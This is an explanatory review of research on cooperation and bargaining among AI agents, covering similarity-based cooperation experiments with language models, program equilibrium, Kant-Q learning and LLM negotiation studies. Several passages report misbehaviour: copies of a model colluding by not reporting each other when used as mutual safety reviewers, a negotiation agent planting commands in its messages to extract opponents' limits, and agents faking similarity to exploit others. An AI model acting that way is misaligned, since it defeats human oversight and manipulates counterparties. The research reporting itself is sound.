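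The best argument for evidential reasoning is that two perfect copies that use it get 2 points each, while two that reason causally get 1 each. An agent that knows its co-player will match its choice can never get the 3 points for defecting while the other cooperates, so it has no reason to plan for them. Causal theorists answer that the game rewards agents for the kind of agent they already are, which they can't change when they choose.

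Functional decision theory, proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, tries to keep what is right in both arguments. As Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) explain in *Kant-Q*, a player facing its twin should ask what their shared reasoning ought to conclude. If the answer is to cooperate, both cooperate. The coffee gene does no reasoning, so giving up coffee would still be pointless. For people, facing such a twin is a thought experiment, but two AI agents may actually run the same program.

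*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds a related idea into a theory of learning. Its idealised agents treat themselves as part of the world, so they predict their own actions along with everything else. When such an agent considers an action, it learns something about agents with similar algorithms. This lets it cooperate in ways that are impossible for agents that treat their own choices as separate from the world.

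### Nine models and a similarity score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (August 2026), Akash Kundu, Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues tested how language models respond to this kind of information. Nine models played a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave it a made-up score, from 0% to 100%, for how similarly the two players reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem. They also told it that the other player had the same information. They collected ten answers from each model at each score.

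Six models always defected at a similarity score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%: Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B. They reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several score levels.

Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but fell back to 0% at higher scores. GPT-4o mixed the two actions at every score and cooperated only slightly more as the score rose.

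The models' written reasoning almost always discussed their own payoff and rarely the total, which suggests that kindness doesn't explain their choices. Arguments like Hofstadter's became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of answers.

Many models treated the similarity score, *s*, as the probability that the co-player would make the same choice as they did. They then had to guess what the co-player would do otherwise. If it would defect, cooperating earns 2*s* points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50%. If it would do the opposite of the model, cooperating still earns 2*s* but defecting earns *s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*, so cooperating is better only above 75%. Kundu and colleagues saw the first assumption more often, but one of Claude's answers at 80% similarity gives 1.6 points for cooperating and 1.4 for defecting, which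 requires the second assumption. A mixture of the two could explain why most models needed a score well above 50% before they always cooperated. Gemini switched sharply to cooperating at 50% when the researchers set it to reason at length.

At a similarity score of 100%, Claude and GPT-5.4 mini reasoned that two identical players would both see that defection is dominant, and so both would defect. This is the defector's reply to Hofstadter, and it explains how a higher score could make Claude cooperate less. But models may be becoming less likely to reason this way. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to view evidential reasoning more favourably.

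### The similarity equilibrium

Kundu and colleagues then defined an equilibrium for players who think this way. Both players start with the same strategy, and each considers switching to another. A player assumes that the co-player will make the same switch with probability *b*, the similarity, and will otherwise keep the original strategy. The original strategy is a similarity equilibrium if no switch raises the player's expected payoff. When *b* is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. When *b* is 1, it is the strategy that is best for each player if both use it, as in Roemer's theory.

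Suppose both players in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate and get 2 points each. A player who switches to defecting expects 1 point if the co-player switches too, which has probability *b*, and 3 points if it does not. The average is *b* + 3(1 − *b*) = 3 − 2*b*, so defecting is no better than cooperating when *b* is at least one half. Now suppose both players defect and get 1 point each. A player who switches to cooperating expects 2 points if the co-player switches too and 0 if it does not. The average is 2*b*, so cooperating is no better than defecting when *b* is at most one half.

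| Similarity | Payoff from leaving mutual cooperation (worth 2) | Payoff from leaving mutual defection (worth 1) | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 | 0.4 | both defect |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | either |
| 80% | 1.4 | 1.6 | both cooperate |

Players can also randomize between the two actions. If both cooperate with probability *x* and one considers changing to *y*, its expected score is 1 + 2(1 − *b*)*x* + (2*b* − 1)*y* points. When *b* is above one half, raising *y* always increases this score, so only full cooperation is stable. When *b* is exactly one half, *y* has no effect on the score, so every common probability is stable.

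Kundu and colleagues tested the theory by changing the payoffs, which determine the threshold. Multiplying all the payoffs by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and doing so made no real difference to the models' choices. If mutual cooperation is worth 10 points and a lone defector gets 11, the threshold falls to 10%. When cooperation brought larger benefits, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma did start to cooperate almost every time at scores of 10% to 30%.

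The theory predicted the models' choices less well with three players. In the public goods game from *CoopEval*, a player loses half a point for each point they contribute. If each of the other two follows with probability *b*, their contributions give the player another *b* points on average, so the similarity threshold for contributing is again 50%. But Claude never contributed, DeepSeek and Gemma contributed at most 42% of the time, and only Gemini contributed at high rates when similarity was 60% or more. Kundu and colleagues point out that at 50% similarity there is only a 25% chance that both of the others follow. That may explain the low rates, but in this game the player gets half a point back even if only one of them follows.

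The theory describes the behavior of many models but does not settle how a rational player should act. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a causal decision theorist who regards similarity as mere correlation would defect at any similarity score.

### Where the score comes from

Kundu and colleagues told five of the models that the similarity score came from one of ten sources, including moral dilemmas, personality tests and questions about Newcomb's problem. The source made little difference. Gemini and Claude cooperated when scores were high, even if the scores came from dice rolls or coin tosses that had nothing to do with either model. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly treated these random scores as noise, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time when a random score reached 100%.

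Gemini, Grok and Qwen also cooperated in some trials when the prompt mentioned a similarity score but said it was unavailable. When the prompt instead gave the equivalent percentage difference between the players, Claude always defected, and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference. These results suggest that mentioning similarity can lead models to cooperate, regardless of what it tells them about the co-player. People showed a similar weakness in a 2004 experiment, where they were more helpful to strangers who supposedly shared their birthday.

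Next, the researchers calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to four sets of questions and had the models play each other. Scores based on moral dilemmas led to an average of 1.73 points, where mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 2. Scores based on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, led to only 1.02, because the models often gave different answers. But when each model read the other's answers and reasoning on that exam and judged for itself how similar they were, the average was 1.62. Whoever chooses the measure can therefore largely determine whether the agents cooperate.

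Kundu and colleagues' best calculated scores were about 72% of the possible gain. They rank this above every mechanism in *CoopEval* except contracts, but they appear to compare their scores from a single game with *CoopEval*'s averages over four. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, *CoopEval*'s repetition, mediation and contracts achieved 77% to 84%, although with a different set of models.

### Programs that read each other

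Two agents that can read each other's code don't need a similarity score. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) imagined players who each submit a program to play the one-shot prisoner's dilemma for them, and each program can read the other before it acts. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and each player earns 2 points. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither player gains by changing programs. Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium.

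Causal decision theorists can accept this solution. The co-player's program reads the program that a player submits, so the player's choice of program causally affects what the co-player does.

Tennenholtz also proved that programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure against hostile opponents. Being able to read each other's code makes their agreements credible, but some of those agreements are unfair. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, one player could always cooperate and average 1 point while the other defects half the time and averages 2.5.

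Comparing texts is fragile, because one extra space is enough to make two otherwise identical programs defect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies a program that instead looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none within a set length. This program can cooperate with programs written quite differently from itself, and no program can exploit it.

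Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of this program cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs, even though each needs a proof about the other before it will cooperate. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic. Roughly, if one can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then one can prove the statement. A proof that these programs cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists and they find it. Duclaux and colleagues have now checked this kind of reasoning by computer.

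Programs can also simulate each other. A simple program of this kind cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise runs the other program and copies its move. When two of these meet, each simulation may start another, but after about 20 on average, one cooperates immediately and all the earlier ones copy it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains that this is harder with three players because each program has two others to simulate, so the number of simulations can keep growing.

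Language models can write short programs that anyone can check line by line, although the models themselves can't be checked that way. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. This accuracy is impressive, but an agent relying on it would have only a weak guarantee of how the other side will behave, especially if the other side is trying to mislead it.

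Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other, then revise them after seeing the other's code. Agents instructed to deceive did not earn much more than their opponents. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) similarly uses language models to interpret another agent's strategy approximately, which is more practical than a proof but less certain.

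### Kant-Q

Agents can also learn Roemer's rule by trial and error. Ordinary Q-learning treats the other players as part of the environment and often ends in defection. Kant-Q, which Bharadwaj and colleagues published in November 2026, estimates what happens when everyone takes the same action. After each step, an agent sees its own reward and a single bit indicating whether all the agents took the same action. It updates its estimate for that action only if they did.

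In a prisoner's dilemma, the agents therefore learn only from mutual cooperation and mutual defection. They never learn how much a lone defector earns, so cooperation looks better than defection. Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that in symmetric games, all the agents' estimates converge on the same values and that acting on these values is a simple Kantian equilibrium. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kant-Q agents learned to cooperate every time, while ordinary Q-learners learned to defect.

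They also tested Kant-Q in a simplified version of the GovSim fishery, in which agents chose among eight catch sizes.

| Agents | Training | Months survived (of 12) | Catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Kant-Q, exploring together | 12 | 120 tons |
| 5 | Kant-Q, exploring separately | 5.4 | 50 tons |
| 5 | Ordinary Q-learning | 1 | 20 tons |
| 200 | Kant-Q, exploring together | 12 | 120 tons |
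| 200 | Kant-Q, exploring separately | 1 | 20 tons |
| 200 | Ordinary Q-learning | 1 | 20 tons |

Agents that explored together used the same random numbers, so they all tried the same catch at the same time. When they explored separately, they almost never matched. Each agent picked a random catch half the time, so the chance that all five would try a given catch that none of them currently favoured was (1/16)⁵, or about one in a million, and with 200 agents it was effectively zero.

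Rewarding Q-learners for the group's average catch also kept the five-agent fishery going under the best settings, and brought in an average of 113 tons per agent. Some of these agents caught much more than others, while agents using Kant-Q all caught the same amount.

Kant-Q agents cooperate because they are designed to, not because they discover that it is in their interest. The method suits a company that runs many identical agents. An agent that has learned to cooperate with copies of itself would keep cooperating with a stranger who always defects, because it learns only from steps in which both choose the same action. The method also requires every agent to face the same situation, so it would not work between a buyer and a seller.

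### Faked similarity and cooperation among copies

An agent can exploit others by persuading them that it is similar to them, then defecting when they cooperate. Since scores made of noise worked on some models, a false score probably would too. A trusted third party could measure similarity, but an agent might behave differently in the test and in the game. Even two honest copies of one model may act differently if their users have given them different instructions.

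A score can also mislead when nobody is cheating. The real scores that Kundu and colleagues calculated were between 62% and 99% for every pair of models, including pairs with GPT-5.4 mini, except when they were based on answers to Humanity's Last Exam. But GPT-5.4 mini defects at any score, while Gemini cooperates at high ones. The two can agree on nearly every moral dilemma and still make opposite choices in the game, which leaves Gemini with nothing. The players need to respond to similarity in the same way, as Hofstadter recognised when he required superrational players to expect superrationality from each other. Testing how agents play this game would measure that better than comparing their answers to other questions, as long as the agents do not change their behaviour afterwards.

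Agents that cooperate only with agents like themselves may treat everyone else badly. Tennenholtz's program, for example, defects against any program that is not a copy of itself, even one that would have cooperated.

Copies might also cooperate when people need them to check each other. Some safety methods have one AI agent review another's work and report problems. Duclaux and colleagues model this as a prisoner's dilemma in which the agents cooperate by not reporting each other. They gave programs varying amounts of information about each other and found that more information made more cooperation possible and helped it spread. A developer who wants honest reviews may therefore prefer a reviewer that knows little about the agent it is checking.

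## Bargaining over how to divide a gain

In a bargaining problem, several deals would benefit both sides, but each side prefers a different one. They can end up with nothing even though neither has tried to cheat the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, both players know what cooperating would mean, but each is tempted not to do it. The enforced contracts in *CoopEval* don't remove the bargaining problem, because the two sides still disagree about the contract's terms.

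### Two fair rules that conflict

Theories of bargaining start from the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if there is no deal. Suppose A and B have 100 units to divide and get nothing if they fail to agree, so the disagreement point is zero for both. Each unit is worth one point to whoever gets it, but B can use only 50. Giving B more than 50 would waste units that A could use, so the efficient deals give A at least 50 and B the rest.

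John Nash proposed in 1950 that the two sides should choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If A gets *a* of the 100 units, the product is *a*(100 − *a*). This peaks at 2,500 when *a* is 50, compared with 2,400 at 60 and 2,100 at 70, so the Nash solution gives each side 50 units.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a different rule in 1975, under which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. A could hope for 100 points and B for 50, so A gets twice as much as B. That gives A about 67 points and B about 33, which is two thirds of the maximum for each.

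The rules differ on whether deals that nobody will choose should matter. If B could use all 100 units, both rules would give 50 points each. B's limit only removes deals worth more than 50 points to B. None of those deals was the Nash solution, so the Nash solution stays the same. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, B's share falls because the most B could get has halved. A can argue that whoever has more to gain should get more. B can reply that being unable to use more than 50 units is no reason to get fewer than 50.

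In the Nash demand game, both sides state their claims at the same time. Each side gets what it claims if there is enough for both, and otherwise both get nothing.

| A's rule | B's rule | A claims | B claims | Points for A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Nash | 50 | 50 | 50, 50 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 67 | 33 | 67, 33 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Nash | 67 | 50 | 0, 0 |
| Nash | Kalai-Smorodinsky | 50 | 33 | 50, 33 |

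If each side insists on the rule that favours it, their claims total 117 units and both get nothing. If each follows the rule that favours the other, they reach a deal but leave 17 units unclaimed. Nash equilibrium doesn't help them choose between the rules, because both agreed splits are equilibria. A player who expects the other to claim 67 does best to claim 33, and one who expects a claim of 50 does best to claim 50.

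### Alternating offers

Ariel Rubinstein showed in 1982 that self-interest can lead two sides to a single division if they take turns making offers and delay shrinks the value of what they get. Suppose they are dividing 100 units, and each round of delay reduces the value of any share by a tenth. Let *x* be the amount that the side making an offer can keep. The other side could refuse and keep *x* in the next round, but that is worth only 0.9*x* now, so it accepts 0.9*x* and no less. Since *x* + 0.9*x* = 100, the first side to make an offer keeps 52.6 units and the other immediately accepts 47.4.

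The more patient side gets more. If each round of delay cuts a deal's value to 90% of what it was for the buyer and 40% for the seller, the buyer gets 94 of 100 units when making the first offer and 84 when the seller goes first. The result depends on patience and the order of offers, not fairness. It assumes that each side knows how patient the other is and believes that the other cares only about its own share.

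### Normative disagreement

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when companies train their agents separately and the agents learn different rules for choosing between efficient outcomes. The paper calls this difference normative disagreement.

In the simplest example, two players each choose a Bach or a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 points and the other 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Bach gives the higher total, but Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Nash's rule favours a coin toss that decides for both, because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 multiply to 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. Neither player can gain by going to a different concert from the other, so neither is tempted to defect.

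The researchers trained small networks to play repeated versions of this game and the prisoner's dilemma, as well as two video games about collecting coins. They used LOLA and a version of tit-for-tat that learns one cooperative way to play and punishes departures from it. They then paired agents that had trained separately. These pairs usually cooperated in the social dilemmas with one obvious way to cooperate. In the two bargaining games, pairs that followed the same rule did slightly worse than partners that had trained together, and pairs that followed different rules did much worse.

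One of the bargaining games has shared coins, which two players must collect together, and private coins, which a player can collect alone. The shared coins benefit one player more than the other, but the players' combined payoff is highest if they collect only shared coins. A rule that counts inequality as well as the combined payoff lets the player who benefits less take a private coin now and then. An agent trained to maximise the combined payoff treated taking a private coin as defection and punished it.

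The remedy was to give an agent several acceptable rules. If its co-player seems to be following another rule on the list, the agent picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behaviour that it still counts as defection. The table shows scores for pairs of tit-for-tat agents in the coin game. A score of 0 is a complete failure to cooperate, and 1 is the best result under one of the two rules.

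| First player's rules | Second player: total only | Second player: total and equality | Second player: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Total and equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score of 0.12 rose to 0.69 when only the second player was flexible and to 0.91 when only the first was. When the rules were swapped, two inflexible agents scored 0.92, probably because each followed the rule that suited the other agent, as in the last row of the earlier table.

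A flexible agent is at a disadvantage against a stubborn one, because it ends up following the stubborn agent's rule. If A and B both accept either rule and toss a coin to choose one, A averages 58 points and B averages 42.

| | B insists on Nash | B accepts either rule |
|---|---|---|
| **A insists on Kalai-Smorodinsky** | 0, 0 | 67, 33 |
| **A accepts either rule** | 50, 50 | 58, 42 |

This is a game of chicken, because each side does best to insist if the other is flexible and to be flexible if the other insists. A company deciding how stubborn to make its agent is therefore playing chicken with the companies whose agents its own will meet.

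Stastny and colleagues prove that no design can avoid this trade-off entirely. Suppose A's agent insists on one rule and B's on the other, and each rule is an equilibrium when both follow it. A then gets at most 50 points, which is what it would get if both agents followed B's rule. If A got more, it would gain by departing from B's rule, so that rule would not be an equilibrium. By the same argument, B gets at most 33. Agents that do better than this against each other must be exploitable in some way.

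The experiments also assumed that each agent knew exactly what the other wanted. Real negotiators have reasons to hide what they want. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, for example, B could raise its share from 33 to 50 by pretending to have a use for all 100 units.

### Ultimatum offers by people

The simplest bargaining experiment is the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers the other a share of a sum of money. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. A proposer who expects the responder to care only about money offers the smallest amount possible.

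In the ultimatum game, people offer about 40% on average, according to a meta-analysis of 37 studies cited by Affonso. Responders often reject offers below 20%, giving up money so that the proposer gets nothing either. In the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse, people usually give only 20 to 30%, so proposers in the ultimatum game are generous partly to avoid rejection.

Offers also vary between societies. In 2001, Joseph Henrich and colleagues reported experiments in fifteen small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum to more than half. Agents that learn what counts as a fair split from different groups of people could therefore follow incompatible rules when they negotiate with each other.

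The size of the sum matters too. In 2011, Steffen Andersen and colleagues reported an experiment with 916 people in villages in north-east India. The sums ranged from 20 rupees to 20,000, or about 1,600 hours of local wages. As the sum grew, proposers offered a smaller share and responders rejected low offers less often. The average offer was only 19%, but the researchers wanted low offers so that they could see how people responded to them. Their instructions pointed out that the lowest offer would earn the proposer the most if the responder cared only about money.

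### Ten language models as proposers

Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, gave almost the same instructions to ten language models. They added a fifth sum of 200,000 rupees and a dictator game, and told the models that they had either no savings or 493 rupees. They ran each model 150 times in each condition. The table gives average ultimatum offers for the sums that people also faced.

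| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more than in the dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | no |
| GPT-4o | 34% | no |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | mostly |
| GPT-4 | 23% | no |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | yes |
| People in India | 19% | not tested |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | no |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | no |

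Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the sum grew, and its offers were already tiny. Savings made nine models less generous but had no clear effect on people. The prompt began by telling the models to respond as if they were human, and repeating this instruction at the end raised the offers of seven models.

Polachek and colleagues conclude that half of the models did not understand the threat of rejection, because they gave at least as much in the dictator game, where the recipient cannot reject the offer, as in the ultimatum game. But the ultimatum instructions also argued that a responder should accept any positive offer. A proposer who expects this has no strategic reason to offer more than the minimum. DeepSeek-R1 was more sceptical of the argument. In one response, it noted that people often reject low offers and that proposers tend to offer 30 to 40%, and it considered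 offering 4 or 5 rupees out of 20. Its most common offer was still one rupee.

The developers rank differently in Affonso's data, which come from a prompt that gives the rules without advice. Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50%, and OpenAI's newest models offered less. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were in both experiments, so either the choice of models or the wording of the prompt could explain the difference. Either way, a developer's name doesn't reliably predict how its models share money.

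### Negotiating a supply contract

Most real negotiations involve several offers and some private information. Walmart already uses software agents from the company Pactum to negotiate with suppliers. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 simulated negotiations. A seller that makes goods for 30 a unit bargains with a buyer that can resell them for 60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment, and both get nothing if they fail. Only the buyer knows whether demand is high or low.

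In the main experiment, each model negotiated with a copy of itself. The agents were told how much value each side lost with every round of delay. The table groups the models by capability and compares their results with the equilibrium for self-interested players.

| Negotiators | Deals | Rounds | Share of possible gain | Share after cost of delay | Deals that lost one side money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
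| Strongest models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | none |

The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time. The strongest models found better contracts than the weakest but took longer, and the value lost to delay cancelled out their advantage. That loss was 10 to 60% of a side's value per round, far more than a few seconds of computer time would normally cost, so Liang and Xu treat it as a stress test. A more worrying result in practice is that the weakest models accepted loss-making contracts in almost a fifth of negotiations, despite instructions in the prompt to refuse them.

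A high deal rate between copies of the same model is weak evidence that agents can overcome normative disagreement, because copies probably have the same standard for a reasonable split. That standard differed quite a bit across the nine models. When copies bargained with each other, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models.

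A stronger model did somewhat better against a weaker one from the same company. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the gain, while the smaller GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. Stronger models did not always have this advantage against other companies' models. Gemini 3 Pro got 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller against the other two companies' best models. Qwen3-Max, one of the strongest models in the test, kept only 27% as a seller.

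The stated cost of delay had the largest effect on the split, in the direction expected from Rubinstein's model. It explained 90% of the variation due to the factors the experiment changed. Liang and Xu point out that a company loses nothing by telling its agent to be more patient than the company really is. But in the experiment, both agents read both sides' patience in their instructions and had no reason to doubt it. A real agent would have to convince the other side that it is patient, and the other side could be making the same claim.

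### A tournament of instructions

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, kept the model the same and varied the instructions. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write prompts for GPT-4o-mini, then had every resulting agent negotiate with every other. In about 120,000 negotiations, the agents bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer. The lease and the job involved several issues, so both sides could gain if each gave way on what mattered less to it. The prompts also reminded agents that they could walk away.

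Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each prompt for warmth and dominance. Warm agents reached significantly more deals but got less for themselves in those deals. In the lease and job negotiations, they still did better overall, because the extra deals made up for the slightly worse terms. Dominant agents got more for themselves when they reached a deal, but dominance didn't significantly change how often they reached one.

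These are correlations from prompts that people wrote freely. People who wrote warm prompts may also have given better advice on other matters, so adding friendly words to an agent's instructions might not have the same effect.

The overall winning agent was designed to prepare in detail before negotiating, by working out its priorities, its limits and what the other side probably wanted. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations, among the highest rates in the tournament, and ranked in the top 7% for the value it obtained for itself. Its opponents also rated it highly. Another agent obtained the most value by planting commands in its messages that made opponents reveal what they would accept. It didn't win overall because it ranked in the bottom 4% for how opponents felt about dealing with it.

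Even the winner's deal rate is far below the 98.9% in Liang and Xu's experiment. The competitors wrote different instructions for their agents, and some wanted to drive a hard bargain, whereas the agents in the supply negotiations had similar instructions and nothing to gain by walking away.

In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had people, language models and specially built statistical agents play the same bargaining games. The statistical agents gained the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive offers.

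### A marketplace with real goods

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested negotiation over people's own belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received $100 to spend. Their agents then posted offers, haggled and closed deals in a Slack channel without asking the employees for approval. The employees exchanged the goods from one run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

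The company ran the market three more times without exchanging goods. In two of those runs, each person had an equal chance of getting an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, while Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

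People did not seem to notice the disadvantage. They gave the two models' deals almost identical fairness ratings. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

Some employees had asked for a tough negotiator and others for a friendly one. Buyers with tough negotiators didn't pay significantly less. Sellers with tough negotiators got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, and the $6 difference was not significant after Anthropic adjusted for this. Asking for more is one way to bargain hard, so the adjustment may have removed part of the effect of toughness. With only 69 people, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

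A tougher instruction therefore had a clear effect within deals in the tournament but no detectable effect in the marketplace. The marketplace agents were more capable, but their owners' instructions were brief interview answers, while the tournament competitors had spent days testing theirs. It is unclear which difference matters more.

### Hard bargaining and defection

Affonso concludes that how much a model demands in bargaining is unrelated to how often it cooperates in social dilemmas. In his Nash demand games, models asked for between 32% and 51% of the total on average.

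His evidence for this is limited. The range comes from games between the sixteen mostly smaller models, which did not include the four Claude models that cooperated about 70% of the time. He also reports that Anthropic's models demanded 32 to 41% and OpenAI's newest models demanded more, which suggests that the more cooperative models may have bargained less hard after all. Almost none of the models asked for more than half, so there was little hard bargaining to explain.

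Comparing other experiments gives some support to his conclusion. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always defected in Cobben and colleagues' bare prisoner's dilemmas. But in the ultimatum game, GPT-5.1 offered 45%, more than any other model in that test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 offered 37%. These results don't show that the models cared about the other player, because a selfish player can also make a generous offer to avoid rejection.

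There are also theoretical reasons to expect cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma to be a poor predictor of agreement in bargaining. Defecting is the dominant action in a one-shot dilemma, but the best demand in bargaining depends on what the other side does. A purely selfish agent would defect in the dilemma but accept an offer of 1% of the total in an ultimatum game, because 1% is better than nothing. An agent committed to fairness might cooperate in the dilemma and reject the same offer. The selfish agent therefore concedes more in bargaining, and two fair-minded agents with different ideas of fairness are more likely to end up with no deal.

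## Norms and fairness in place of self-interest

An agent that turns down an unfair offer gives up points on purpose, so the self-interested player of the earlier sections is a poor model of it. Researchers have proposed several replacements. Economists who study social preferences still assume that the player maximises utility, but they include fairness in that utility. Contractualists want an agent to do what everyone affected would agree to. The theory of appropriateness is the furthest from game theory, because its player does what someone like itself usually does in that kind of situation, without maximising anything.

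### Disliking inequality

In 1999, Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two players, it is:

*U* = own payoff − α × (how far behind the player is) − β × (how far ahead the player is)

The weight α stands for envy and β for guilt, and both are zero for a selfish player. In a larger group, the player compares itself with each of the others and averages the differences. The table applies the formula to the prisoner's dilemma from the first section.

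| Player's utility | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −3α |
| **Defect** | 3 − 3β | 1 |

Defecting against a cooperator brings 3 points but puts the player 3 ahead, so it is worth 3 − 3β. Cooperating is worth 2, which is at least as good if β is at least one third. Cooperating with a defector leaves the player 3 behind and is never worth more than 0, so defecting is the best reply to a defector whatever the weights are. Two players with enough guilt are therefore playing a stag hunt.

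They still need to trust each other. If α and β are both one half, cooperating is better only if the other player cooperates with probability above 5/6. With the same guilt but no envy, the threshold would be 2/3. Envy makes cooperation harder here because a lone cooperator falls behind and has no way to punish the defector. The model fits the finding that people cooperate more when they expect their partner to.

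The formula fits less well when people divide money. In the dictator game, giving away one unit costs the giver one unit and narrows the gap by two. A player should therefore give exactly half if β is above one half, and nothing if it is lower. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) reports that most people offer between 10% and 50%, so many of them choose amounts that the formula rules out.

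*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) also estimates these weights for Google's Gemma, using the ultimatum game, and finds about 0.45 for envy and 0.54 for guilt. Fehr and Schmidt expected people to have more envy than guilt, though the evidence is mixed. A player with Gemma's weights should cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma if it thinks the other player is at least 79% likely to cooperate.

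That prediction is shaky, because the estimate does not match Gemma's behaviour. A responder with an envy weight of 0.45 should reject any offer below about 24% of the total, but Gemma accepted every positive offer. Mistakes can also look like generosity or spite. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tries to separate mistakes from real generosity or spite by estimating a model's social weights together with how reliably it picks the better option and how often it answers at random.

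### Guilt and envy in learning agents

Hughes and colleagues added guilt and envy to the rewards of small networks that learned two video games in groups of five. In Cleanup, the agents eat apples, which grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back only where enough other apples remain nearby. An agent can also fine another, in which case it loses 1 point and the other loses 50. Agents without the added guilt and envy found no good outcome for the group in either game.

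In Cleanup, guilt solved the problem. Two of the five agents began cleaning regularly, and the group collected far more apples. Envy didn't help, because fining an agent for eating apples doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but one envious agent could protect the apples by fining agents that picked too many. The fines used up much of the group's gain.

Some of the benefit came from timing. Overpicking does its damage slowly, so ordinary training has trouble connecting the action with the harm, whereas the inequality it creates appears immediately. When the researchers delayed the guilt or envy signal, it stopped helping, so inequality seems to have served as an early warning as well as an incentive to be fair.

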